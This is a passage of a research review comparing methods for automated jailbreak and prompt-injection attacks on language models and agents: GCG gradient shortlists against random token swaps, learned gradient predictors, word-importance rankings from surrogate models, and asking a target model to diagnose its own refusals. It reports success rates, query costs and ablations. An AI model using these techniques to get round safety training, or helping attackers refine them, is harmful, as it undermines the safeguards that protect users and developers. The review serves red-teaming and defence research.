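Ranking positions doesn't help choose the new token, and there are far more tokens than positions. Twenty positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens give two million single swaps, or 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings if all twenty tokens can change. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which looked for the replies that a grading model scores highest and lowest, describes exhaustive search as possible for single tokens but computationally prohibitive for longer sequences.

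Gradient methods shortlist single swaps with a first-order approximation, which extends the slope at the current token in a straight line. As Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write it for GCG,

L(e_v) ≈ L(e_i) + ∇L · (e_v − e_i)

L is the score that the search is meant to lower, e_i is the embedding of the current token, and e_v is the embedding of a candidate. ∇L is the list of slopes of L at e_i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model already stores every token's embedding, so one gradient is enough to estimate all two million changes.

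The approximation can fail when a swap changes the embedding a lot and the score is a curved function of the embedding. For example, suppose an embedding is a single number e and the score is L = (e − 1)². The current token is at 0, where L is 1 and the slope is −2. A candidate at 1 has a predicted change of −2 and a true change of −1, which is the best possible. The approximation ranks a candidate at 3 above it, with a predicted change of −6, but that swap actually raises L by 3.

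Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the estimated change depends on both the length of the jump and how well it lines up with the downhill direction. Xu and colleagues point out that a long jump in a poor direction can therefore outrank a shorter one in a better direction.

GCG's exact tests catch these errors, and other methods are designed to reduce them. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models mishandle, restricts the search to nearby tokens, where the approximation is most accurate. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) averages several randomly chosen first-order approximations.

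*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured the approximation's accuracy on dense retrievers, which are search systems that compare texts as lists of numbers. The swap ranked first by gradient was the best one 9% of the time, and the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time. By comparison, ten tokens picked at random from the paper's example vocabulary of 32,500 would include the best one about 0.03% of the time.

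The estimates look weaker in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which searched for text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, improvements were almost as common near the bottom of the ranking as near the top. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the gradient did help find the occasional very good swap. It undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found no significant advantage for gradients over random candidates in one controlled comparison of whole searches.

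There is thus room for a better predictor, but the computing it needs per prediction matters as much as its accuracy. A self-explainer that scored one swap at a time would need two million queries to rank them all. If it were as large as the target, that would take at least as much computing as testing every swap directly. A useful predictor has to score many swaps at once, as the gradient does, or score only a shortlist.

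### Who gains at each level of access

An attacker with the weights can already compute gradients and test the effect of deleting words, so a predictor could save them only computing time. Self-explainers like the ones Li and colleagues trained might not save even that, because asking a copy of the target about a deletion takes about as much computing as testing the deletion.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested a predictor that needs much less computation. It is a linear formula that estimates the gradient from values the model computes while reading the prompt, so the attack can skip the backward pass. They used the estimates in GCG and kept its exact tests. The search ran roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast on three small open models, with similar success rates. The time spent on exact tests limited the gain.

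The speed-up was larger for attacks that alter embeddings directly and need no exact tests. Throughput on Qwen3-4B rose about twelvefold in the simplest version, while the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Users can't carry out this kind of attack through a chat window because they can only send text.

The time spent training the predictor also reduces the savings. In one embedding test, training took about three to four minutes, and the time saved made up for it only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts. A new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new predictor. A developer who tests each model on thousands of prompts could make up the training time more easily than an attacker who wants one working prompt.

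Someone without the weights has more to gain, because the predictions would give them information they could otherwise get only through queries. Ciosek and colleagues note that estimating a gradient through queries alone typically takes hundreds to thousands of runs per example. But an outsider would first need a predictor, and the obvious source is the developer. If the developer offered a tool that ranked all 40 words in one call, the total in the main example would fall from 46.25 queries to 7.25. With an explainer like Li and colleagues', the ranking would take 40 calls, and the attacker would save nothing if these counted against the same limit as ordinary queries.

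An outsider could also train a predictor on the target's replies. If training took about 25,000 calls, the scale of Li and colleagues' hint experiment, the calls saved relative to blind editing would make up for those used in training after roughly 570 prompts. This assumes a precision of 0.8, which may be optimistic for a predictor that starts from a different model.

The other possibility is to use a surrogate, which needs no queries to the target. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-in models give less faithful rankings of which parts of a text matter. They could still help under the cost model, where a ranking that needs no target queries cuts 50 tries to 12.5 even with a precision of only 0.4. A poor surrogate probably hurts more when choosing new tokens than when ranking existing words, because useful swaps are much rarer than important words.

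The attacker can measure the surrogate's input sensitivity directly, but training a predictor on the surrogate could save time across many attacks. *White-to-Black* (2019) trained a separate model on examples that HotFlip had generated, partly because HotFlip starts from scratch on each text.

Even with a good predictor, someone writing a prompt injection would have to guess the rest of the prompt to rank the words of their document.

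## Experiments that change only the source of the guesses

The calculations above used an assumed rate of correct guesses. Measuring how much the guesses help in a real search is harder, because two attacks usually differ in several ways. One may test more versions, edit more tokens or start from better text, and any of these could explain why it succeeds more often.

A cleaner experiment keeps the search fixed and changes only the source of the candidate swaps. This is easy with GCG because it uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then chooses a swap from it by exact tests. An experimenter can fill the shortlist with random tokens instead. If the random version does as well, the gradient gave no advantage over random guesses in that setting.

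The comparison is fair only if the random version also keeps its progress. Suppose a text has ten positions, 1% of tokens are right for each, and the score shows when a position is right. Guessing randomly at one position at a time, and keeping each right token, takes about 1,000 tries on average, while redrawing all ten tokens on every try takes about 10²⁰.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with a baseline attack called RandomToken, mostly on classifiers such as spam filters. They designed RandomToken to resemble GCG without the gradient, but it redraws all ten tokens on every try and keeps no progress from earlier tries. Each try takes much less computation than a round of GCG, so they allowed many more of them. RandomToken is a reasonable measure of what random guessing can achieve, but the gap between its results and GCG's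 combines the benefit of the gradient with the benefit of keeping progress.

### Gradients against random swaps

Pandya and colleagues, in *May I have your Attention?*, ran a properly matched comparison to find out why GCG does so badly against SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. They chose 50 random examples from the dataset SecAlign's developers had used. In each, a planted instruction told the model to print a fixed word, and the search could edit 20 tokens after the instruction.

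Both versions of the search started from the same random tokens, ran for 500 steps and tested 512 candidates exactly at each step. The guided version drew its candidates from the 256 tokens that the gradient ranked highest for each position, and the unguided version drew them from 256 random tokens for each position. Both picked positions at random, so they differed only in which tokens they could try there.

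For each example, the researchers subtracted the lowest L that the unguided search reached from the lowest L that the guided search reached, so a negative difference favours the gradient. They repeated this with up to five starting points per example and averaged the differences. As they averaged more runs, the mean across the 50 examples went from 0.7 to −0.1 to −0.2, and the standard deviation fell from 8.4 to 3.5 to 2.5.

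All three means are within one standard error of zero. A rough 95% range for the last is −0.9 to 0.5. Because L is a logarithm, the gradient could make the target reply up to about 2.4 times as probable on average as random swaps do, or random swaps could make it up to 1.6 times as probable as the gradient does. So the experiment rules out a large average benefit from the gradient but not a modest one.

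Luck affected the results far more. In the single-run comparison, a difference of one standard deviation means one version made the target reply over 4,000 times as probable as the other did. A researcher who ran each version once could easily have reported a huge advantage for either. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the starting tokens and other random choices largely determine whether GCG beats an unguided search.

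The experiment is limited because it measured L, and a lower L doesn't always mean a successful attack. It also used a setting in which GCG does poorly. In a separate test with 20 editable tokens, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of 40 examples against a Llama-3 model with the SecAlign defence. Training a model to resist planted instructions may make its gradients less informative, so gradients could be more useful against ordinary models.

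Pandya and colleagues suspect that the score is the problem, because the slope of L at the current tokens poorly predicts L after a swap. With 25 editable tokens, using a different internal signal raised success on the defended Llama-3 from 32.5% to 57.5%. A model's internals can therefore provide useful guidance even where the gradient of L adds little.

### The same comparison on agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) repeated the comparison on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action the attacker wanted. A program checked this by inspecting the simulated accounts and files afterwards, so the experiment measured what the agent did rather than a change in L.

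The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, working in a simulated team chat and a simulated office with email, a calendar and files. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient proposals about 25%. The researchers ran each search four times with different random seeds, and at least one run succeeded on about 67% of the test cases with random proposals and 50% with gradient proposals.

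Random proposals' lead could easily be luck. The two environments contain 40 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. If Hofer and colleagues used all of them, 67% against 50% is about 27 cases against 20. It seems safer to conclude that gradients gave no clear help than that they did harm. The researchers suggest that L is too irregular for local slopes to help much, and that random proposals explore more widely.

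Random proposals are also very different from random text. Hofer and colleagues separately tried surrounding the planted instruction with random tokens without searching, and GCG did significantly better. Most of the improvement seems to come from the exact tests.

The two experiments agree, but they are not fully independent. Hofer and colleagues built their version of GCG on code from Pandya and colleagues, so any flaw in how that code uses gradients could have affected both results. Both experiments also concern prompt injection, so neither shows directly what would happen with jailbreaks.

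For jailbreaks, Hofer and colleagues cite *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), which introduces RAILS, a search that improves a text through random changes. They say it matches gradient-based methods. But RAILS also uses a modified score and a different rule for choosing among earlier candidates. It shows that a strong attack doesn't need gradients, though not how well GCG would work if someone removed only its gradients.

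### Why random guesses can compete

Simple probability explains part of the result. A set of 512 random swaps has an over 99% chance of including at least one from the best 1% of all swaps, which the exact tests will then find. If any such swap is good enough, better guesses can hardly improve on this.

The table compares random candidates with those from an imaginary guide that makes swaps from the best 1% three times as common among the candidates:

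| Exact tests per step | Chance of including a top-1% swap, random | Chance with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28% | 62% |
| 128 | 72% | 98% |
| 512 | 99% | nearly 100% |

A guide therefore helps most when the searcher can run only a few tests. It also helps when good swaps are rare, as they probably are late in a search. If only 0.1% of swaps would help, 512 random candidates have a 40% chance of including at least one. A guide that triples the share of helpful swaps among the candidates raises that chance to 79%.

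Pandya and colleagues tested 512 candidates at each step and Hofer and colleagues tested 256. Such large numbers help random guessing, so repeating the experiments with 16 or 32 candidates would be a harder test of it. An attacker who pays for every query is more likely to be limited to such small numbers than one who runs an open model on their own hardware.

Prediction could still be useful even if experiments find no benefit from gradients, because gradients are far from perfect predictors. By the same arithmetic, a perfect predictor would identify the best swap and need one test per step, or none, instead of 512.

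Cardoso and colleagues compared two sources of candidates more closely in their search for text that activates chosen features inside a model. This work, called feature visualization, is meant to help researchers understand the model, but the search uses the same gradient shortlist as GCG. For each of 50 features, they took saved searches and generated 64 new candidates from the gradient's shortlist and 64 from the model's own predictions of likely words. They recorded which candidates were improvements and where the gradient had ranked them.

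Within the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, rank was only weakly related to how common improvements were, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. But when the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those the gradient ranked well. So the gradient seems to partly separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but to order the promising ones badly.

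Gradient shortlists also miss some useful swaps. When candidates came from the model's own word predictions, some of the improvements ranked very high by gradient, but others ranked near the bottom, where a gradient shortlist would never have included them. The two sources of guesses therefore find partly different swaps. ADAPT, the method Cardoso and colleagues propose, combines them and beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. It also starts from better text and manages its candidates differently, so the new guesses account for only part of its advantage.

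Like Pandya and colleagues, they found in their other tests that luck affects the results. Repeated GCG searches from the same starting text reached very different activations, with a median range equal to 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. In 62% of cases, starting from text written by a language model gave better results than starting from random tokens. Choosing a good starting point and running several searches may therefore help as much as improving the guesses.

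### Evidence that better guesses help

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well the gradient's ranking of swaps agrees with their true effects, using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Over 640 samples, the coefficient was only 0.044. Penalising tokens far from the current one, where the gradient is least reliable, raised it to 0.285.

The 0.044 figure makes gradients look worse than they are because it covers only tokens already on the shortlist. Among the 256 fastest runners in a large marathon, past times may be poor predictors of who will finish first, but almost all of these runners would beat one picked at random. The same could be true of a gradient shortlist, and the results from Cardoso and colleagues suggest that this is partly the case.

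The complete *Faster-GCG* method also favours candidates with better ranks and skips versions it has already tested. It needed 32,000 exact tests per attack, compared with 256,000 for standard GCG, and succeeded 78.1% of the time on average across five open models. Repeats made up about 6% of GCG's tests, so skipping them can explain only a little of the saving, and most of it probably comes from better guesses.

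This is the strongest sign that accurate prediction could make a search more efficient, although the comparison is between good and bad uses of the gradient and includes no random version. If random proposals match standard GCG on these models too, the corrected gradient must beat random proposals by a wide margin. But the evidence that random proposals match standard GCG comes from prompt injection, not jailbreaks, and none of these studies compared random proposals, standard GCG and the corrected gradient in the same experiment.

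Xu and colleagues made a similar change to the ranking. It first looks for swaps that point in the right direction and only then considers the size of the step. When they tested this change separately from the rest of their attack, it raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps. The gradient was the same, so GCG's usual ranking apparently does not use some of the information in it.

*PAL* (2024) describes an attack that can query the target model but has no access to its gradients, so it uses a second model on the attacker's own machine to guide the search. A simplified version that drops the second model and draws candidates at random had some success against Llama-2-7B, but less than the guided version.

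However, the random version cost only 40% as much to run. For the same money, an attacker could run it two and a half times as long, which might or might not close the gap. The full attack also uses the second model for more than gradients. It runs the model to help select candidates and can fine-tune it during the search. The comparison shows that these uses help in combination, which is some evidence that surrogates are valuable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the gradient from the rest.

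Gradients do seem clearly informative in search engines that compare texts as lists of numbers. In the test by Su and colleagues described earlier, the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one far more often than a random swap would have been. Such a search engine scores a text by a fairly simple comparison of two lists, whereas L depends on the probability of every token in a reply. This may be why gradients are a poorer guide to L.

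### Predicting the gradient itself

The linear predictor that Ciosek and colleagues tested bears more directly on whether predictions of sensitivity help attackers. It works from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed partway through reading the prompt. The formula is

g ≈ Ah + b

In the formula g = Ah + b, h is the hidden state and g is the predicted gradient. The researchers fit A, a table of coefficients, and b, a list of constants, to examples. Suppose h and g are single numbers, and the training examples pair h = 0, 1 and 2 with gradients of 1, 3 and 5. The best fit is A = 2 and b = 1. For a new prompt with h = 1.5, the formula predicts a gradient of 4 without a backward pass.

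To collect examples, the researchers ran ordinary forward and backward passes on training prompts and recorded the hidden states with the true gradients. They scaled each token's gradient to the same length so that the predictor would learn its direction. They fitted the formula by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. They prove that a linear formula gives the best prediction in an idealised, infinitely wide network, but a more complicated formula might do better in a real one.

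The first set of experiments altered embeddings directly, which requires control of the model's internals. The simplest attack nudges every number in the prompt's embeddings once, in the direction the gradient indicates. On Qwen3-4B, the predictor nearly halved the success rate but raised the number of successful attacks per second from 0.65 to 4.11. Attempts were much faster, partly because the program can stop running the model as soon as it has the hidden state it needs.

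Whether this is an improvement depends on the user's goal. Someone generating thousands of examples to train a safer model may care about successes per second. For an attack on one particular prompt, the success rate matters more, and the true gradient does much better on that measure when the attack takes more steps. With ten steps on Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time using the true gradient and 3.9% using the predicted one. Ciosek and colleagues think prediction errors build up from step to step.

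The break-even point given earlier, 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts, comes from a one-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B in which the predictor saved about an eighth of a second per attack. That range includes attacks that failed, and other kinds of attack would have different break-even points.

In the same case, Ciosek and colleagues trained one predictor on each of two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and tested both predictors on HarmBench. They measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the predicted and true gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

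| Source of the gradient | Cosine similarity to true gradient | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1 | 6.1% |
| Predictor trained on HarmBench | 0.39 | 12.6% |
| Predictor trained on JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 20.7% |

In these experiments, more attacks succeeded when the gradient predicted input sensitivity less accurately. A true gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it may not give the best direction for a larger step. The formula also pools information from many prompts, which might smooth out irregularities.

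This pattern doesn't hold for every attack. On JailbreakBench, a slightly different one-step attack on the same model succeeded 22% of the time with the true gradient and 4% with the predicted one. That test had only 50 prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. The relationship between accuracy and success seems to depend heavily on the details of the attack.

### Predicted gradients in GCG

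In the second set of experiments, which used GCG, the predicted gradient affected only which candidates the program considered. The table gives results for two models, including a baseline that attached random tokens without searching:

| Model and test set | Random tokens, no search | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Successes per second, true | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
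| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

True and predicted gradients succeeded about equally often, with differences within the margin of error. The researchers calculate that the predictor produced successes at 2 to 2.4 times the rate of the true gradient. Both versions mostly failed against Qwen3-4B. On HarmBench, the true gradient succeeded 5.0% of the time and the predicted one 4.4%, and neither succeeded on JailbreakBench.

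The similar success rates are consistent with two explanations. The predictor may capture most of what GCG needs from the gradient, or GCG may need so little from the gradient that almost any reasonable shortlist would work.

The random baseline makes one blind draw per prompt. It never measures L, compares candidates or keeps an improvement, and Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a version of GCG with random proposals. Its low success rates therefore show that searching helps, but not that the predicted gradients chose better candidates than chance would have.

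The missing version with random proposals also matters for the speed claim. The predictor saves time by avoiding the backward pass, but random proposals avoid it too, and they need no hidden states or training. If they succeeded as often as they did in Hofer and colleagues' study, they would be at least as fast as the predictor and much simpler. But Ciosek and colleagues ran GCG for only 25 steps, compared with 500 and 800 in the other two studies. Good guesses could matter more in such a short search, so the predictor might beat random proposals.

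## Experiments that rank the words of a prompt by importance

A word ranking helps an attacker choose where to edit, but unlike the gradient in GCG, it doesn't help choose the replacement words, so those have to come from another source. Early experiments on text classifiers usually used a list of synonyms. In recent experiments on chat models, a language model does the rewriting, and some researchers have also asked the target model why an attack failed.

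### Rankings in attacks on text classifiers

Many attacks on classifiers rank the words of a text and replace them in order of importance until the label changes. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) noticed that papers proposing a new search often also changed the rules for acceptable replacements, and looser rules make almost any search more successful. They therefore kept the rules constant and changed only the search. One of their targets was BERT, a 2018 language model, in versions trained to classify Yelp reviews, film reviews, and sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from the other.

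Ranking by deletion takes one query per word. The main alternative, greedy search, tries every synonym of every word, keeps the best single change and repeats the search. Making ten changes to a 150-word review, with five synonyms per word, takes about 7,300 queries by greedy search. With a ranking it takes 200, 150 to rank the words and 50 to try synonyms.

Yoo and colleagues also included a version that replaces words in random order but chooses synonyms the same way, so comparing the two shows how much it helps to know where to edit. The table shows success rates and average queries per successful attack on BERT, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and no query limit.

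| Texts | Greedy search | Ranking by deletion | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 63.2%, 1,480 queries | 54.3%, 238 queries | 53.9%, 118 queries |
| Film reviews | 59.4%, 69 queries | 54.0%, 40 queries | 53.4%, 24 queries |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 49.6%, 19 queries | 46.7%, 30 queries | 46.2%, 11 queries |

Random order succeeded almost as often as the ranking and used half as many queries, or slightly more than half. Without a query limit, both versions can reach every word, so the order has less effect on the final success rate. But with substitutes from another database, HowNet, the ranking succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews and random order on only 72.3%. This gap may arise because the altered text must stay similar to the original, and changes to unimportant words use up the permitted amount of change without affecting the label.

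On SNLI, ranking words by deletion took more queries than greedy search and succeeded less often. The sentences are short and their words seem to have few acceptable synonyms, so trying every substitution takes few queries, and ranking the words first uses more queries than it saves.

Yoo and colleagues also measured success under different query budgets. On both kinds of review, the ranking methods did well with small budgets, but slower searches such as greedy search overtook them with larger ones. Ranking by deletion beat random order at all but the smallest budgets, where the ranking took up most of the queries. The model of query use above would predict this pattern.

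Ranking words by deleting them or blanking them out worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons. An attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities therefore gains little from also having its weights, at least for choosing which words to edit.

Rankings can also help an attacker who sees only the label. *LimeAttack* (2023) ranks words with LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results. With a budget of 1,000 queries, replacing this ranking with random choice lowered the success rate against BERT by 9% on one set of film reviews and 6% on another. The random version also changed more words and used more queries.

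### Learning the ranking elsewhere

An attacker can save queries by using other data to learn how to rank words. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, trained a network to pick out the few words that a classifier needs to label a text correctly. To attack a classifier of film reviews, for example, they trained the network on Yelp reviews. The network then ranked the words of each new text without querying the target.

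*Explain2Attack* compares its method with TextFooler, a 2019 attack that ranks words by deleting them. Against BERT on IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, TextFooler used 980.5 queries per attack and *Explain2Attack* used 873.5. The two attacks were about equally successful. On film reviews averaging 20 words, *Explain2Attack* saved no queries, using 184.1 to TextFooler's 181.6.

The learned ranking saved 107 queries, only about half of what a ranking that uses no queries should save on a 215-word review. It was apparently less accurate, because the attack had to change 22 words on average instead of 18.7. Apart from the ranking, both attacks used about 40 queries per changed word, so the extra changes required roughly 130 more queries.

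Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, tried to make the ranking more accurate by training the network on the target's own outputs. This reduced queries per attack by 4 to 14% in three of four cases but increased them by 48% in the fourth. Collecting the outputs also takes queries. In another version, they collected outputs for 5,000 of the target's test texts, which would take 5,000 queries at one per text. The largest reduction in that version was about 20 queries per attack, so it would take about 250 attacks to make up for the queries used in collection. In two of the four cases, that version did not reduce queries per attack.

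Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, combined position importance with replacement value. They multiplied attention scores from a separate model by an estimate of how much a synonym would change the target's output. To save queries, they grouped similar versions of the text and tested only one from each group. These are their results for BERT on IMDB reviews:

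| Order of replacement | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 508 | 13.3% |
| Attention scores only | 94.0% | 851 | 9.3% |
| Attention scores and estimated effect of synonyms | 96.4% | 563 | 7.5% |

The full ranking used slightly more queries than random order but nearly halved the number of words changed. Ranking by position importance alone achieved much of that reduction, but it used by far the most queries. Fewer changes could be especially useful in a jailbreak, where too many edits may change the request itself.

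### A surrogate's ranking in jailbreaks

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking a prompt's words makes jailbreaks easier for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. The open model Llama-3.1-8B, used as a surrogate for the target, scored the words of each prompt by how much they seemed to contribute to refusal. An attack model, Vicuna-13B, then rewrote the high-scoring passages. A separate scorer, also based on the surrogate, directed further attempts towards the versions that seemed least likely to be refused.

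The researchers used harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and allowed up to 100 queries for each. On Gemma-7B, a small open model, the attack reached a 90% success rate within 18 queries, while the best rival attack needed 62. Across six small open models, the attack's average success rate was 63.8% with ten queries, compared with 42.7% for the best rival. With 25 queries, it was 92.2%, compared with 63.6%.

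The attack also worked on commercial models. With 25 queries, it succeeded 84.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best competing attacks reached 61.5% and 28.0%, respectively.

To test how much the ranking contributed, Chen and colleagues ran their own system with edits at random places, since the rival attacks differ from it in many other ways. The version with the ranking consistently did better on the three targets they tried, with budgets of 10 to 25 queries. They present the results as a chart and call the gap significant. This comparison is good evidence that the choice of where to edit matters in jailbreaks.

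But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because many random edits fall on words like "the". In the ranked version, Vicuna used the surrogate's scores to pick one to three meaningful phrases and was told to ignore such words. It might have picked much the same phrases without the scores, since the words that make a request sound harmful are usually obvious. The paper doesn't test a version in which Vicuna picks the phrases unaided, which would have shown how much the scores add.

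Chen and colleagues also tried other surrogates and other attack models. The table gives average success rates over the six open targets.

| Surrogate | Attack model | 10 queries | 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-13B | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | 60.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | 82.5% | 93.8% |

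Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of attack model and the choice of surrogate don't matter much. This is roughly true with 25 queries, by which point most attacks have succeeded. With ten queries, however, using Gemma-3-12B as the attack model raised the success rate by almost 19 percentage points, while changing the surrogate had practically no effect. The rewriting model's skill therefore seems to matter a great deal when queries are scarce.

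The choice of surrogate may have little effect because different models are sensitive to the same words, or because the scores add little to what the attack model can infer without them. An attacker could use cheap open models in either case, but predictions of input sensitivity would be valuable only in the first.

Each of these versions also used a scorer built on its surrogate to direct further attempts, so the scorer's contribution is unclear. The classifier MD-Judge labeled each attack a success or a failure. Chen and colleagues argue that comparisons between attacks are still fair because the same classifier was used for all of them. The comparisons may be unfair if some attacks drift further from the original request than others and MD-Judge still labels the replies harmful.

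All nine target models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on newer models. Under the cost model, a ranking could be even more useful against models that are harder to attack.

### Whether models react to the same words

Chen and colleagues justify using a surrogate by showing that models agree about which prompts call for refusal. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then compared how the classifiers ranked new prompts. The rank correlations between models were often close to 0.9.

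The test mixed harmful and harmless prompts, which makes this agreement less impressive. If half the prompts were harmful, and two models ranked all of them above the harmless ones but ordered the prompts within each group at random, the rank correlation would still be about 0.75. The test also compared whole prompts, whereas the attack relies on agreement about individual words.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured how much adding a word to a prompt shifts a model's internal values in a direction associated with refusal. It ranked words by this shift in eight open models, including several from the recent Qwen3.5 family. The rank correlations between Qwen3.5-4B's list and those of the other seven models ranged from 0.36 to 0.76.

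*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) also reports both shared and model-specific triggers. Similar words often led models from the same family to refuse harmless requests. Some triggers, such as words about theft or insults, were common to several families, while the Llama models reacted to a more varied set.

A surrogate can probably be useful even with moderate agreement, because it only has to find the most sensitive phrase in one prompt, not rank the whole vocabulary correctly.

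Zhang and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that individual words affect refusals. They took harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused and used the model's internal values to find an influential word in each. Replacing this word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. The ranking identified words that mattered, but most of the refusals remained after a single synonym replacement.

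Another of their results casts doubt on scoring words by attention, as Chen and colleagues do. Just before Qwen3.5-4B began its reply, it attended no more to harmful words than to neutral ones. Direct attention to the added word accounted for about 1% of the shift towards refusal. Chen and colleagues use a different surrogate and chose the part of it that seemed most relevant to refusal, so their scores may be better than this result suggests. But it does make it more plausible that the attack model contributed much to the choice of phrases.

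### Asking the target why an attack failed

An attacker can also ask the target model to explain its refusal. The answer may identify the words that caused the refusal and suggest how to change them. Models that haven't been trained to explain their outputs often give inaccurate accounts of what those outputs depend on, but an inaccurate explanation could still help an attacker.

Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, used GPT-4 both as the target and as the model that rewrote the prompt. When GPT-4 refused, the system prompted it to explain the failure and then write a new version. A later stage worked on the reply instead of the prompt. On 50 harmful requests, the whole attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average of 6.7 queries. The best attack it was compared with succeeded 74% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries.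 A person judged the new attack's replies.

It is not clear how much the explanations helped. Rewriting the prompt without the later stage succeeded on only 68% of the requests, with two attempts at each. The later stage succeeded 58% of the time when it started from a standard refusal message, without a rewritten prompt. Much of the success therefore didn't depend on what the explanations contained.

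Ramesh and colleagues say the explanation step matters because well-aligned models immediately refuse a direct request to improve a failed attack. By this account, the explanation helps by changing the conversation, whether or not it correctly identifies the cause of the refusal. The paper did not test irrelevant or false explanations, so its results do not separate this effect from any benefit of a correct explanation.

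*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The targets were agents working in simulated business software, and a program checked whether each attack achieved its goal. After a failed attack, one model diagnosed the failure and another wrote the next attempt. The researchers varied whether each of these two jobs went to the target in its original session or to a separate copy of the same model.

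| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy | Separate copy | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate copy | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target's own diagnosis raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.4 points for prompt injections and 2.9 for harmful requests made directly by the user. A smaller test with GPT-5.5 gave results in the same order.

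This gain does not show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because both critics were the same model. The target had access to everything in its session, while the separate copy worked from a record of it. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from the session, success fell by 6 to 17 points. That reasoning may already contain the reason for the refusal, which the model can repeat.

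The target was much worse at writing the next attack. It refused to help in 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate copy did the writing. Success also fell sharply in one setup where refusals were rare, so the target apparently wrote weaker attacks even when it agreed to help. Using one model for both jobs worked well for Ramesh and colleagues in 2024 but seems to work poorly against these newer models.

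The benefits of self-diagnosis also depend on who uses it. Someone attacking a chatbot directly can ask it to explain a refusal. Self-diagnosis helped most with attacks that plant instructions in an email, but these attackers usually can't access the session in which the agent reads the email, so they would need to run a copy of the agent. A developer testing an agent can access the session and can often read the agent's reasoning too.

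Feedback can help an attacker even when it doesn't explain why an attempt failed. *CoER* (2026) tested a trained attack model that could try up to three prompt injections against Qwen3.5-9B and see the result of each. It succeeded 38.75% of the time with full feedback and 29.57% with none. Giving it the history from other tasks instead of from the current one lowered success by only 2.78 percentage points. Much of the benefit may therefore not depend on knowing exactly why a particular attempt failed.

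### Why rankings can help when gradient shortlists do not

These results need not conflict with the experiments in which random proposals matched gradients, because the two kinds of experiment use predictions for different purposes.

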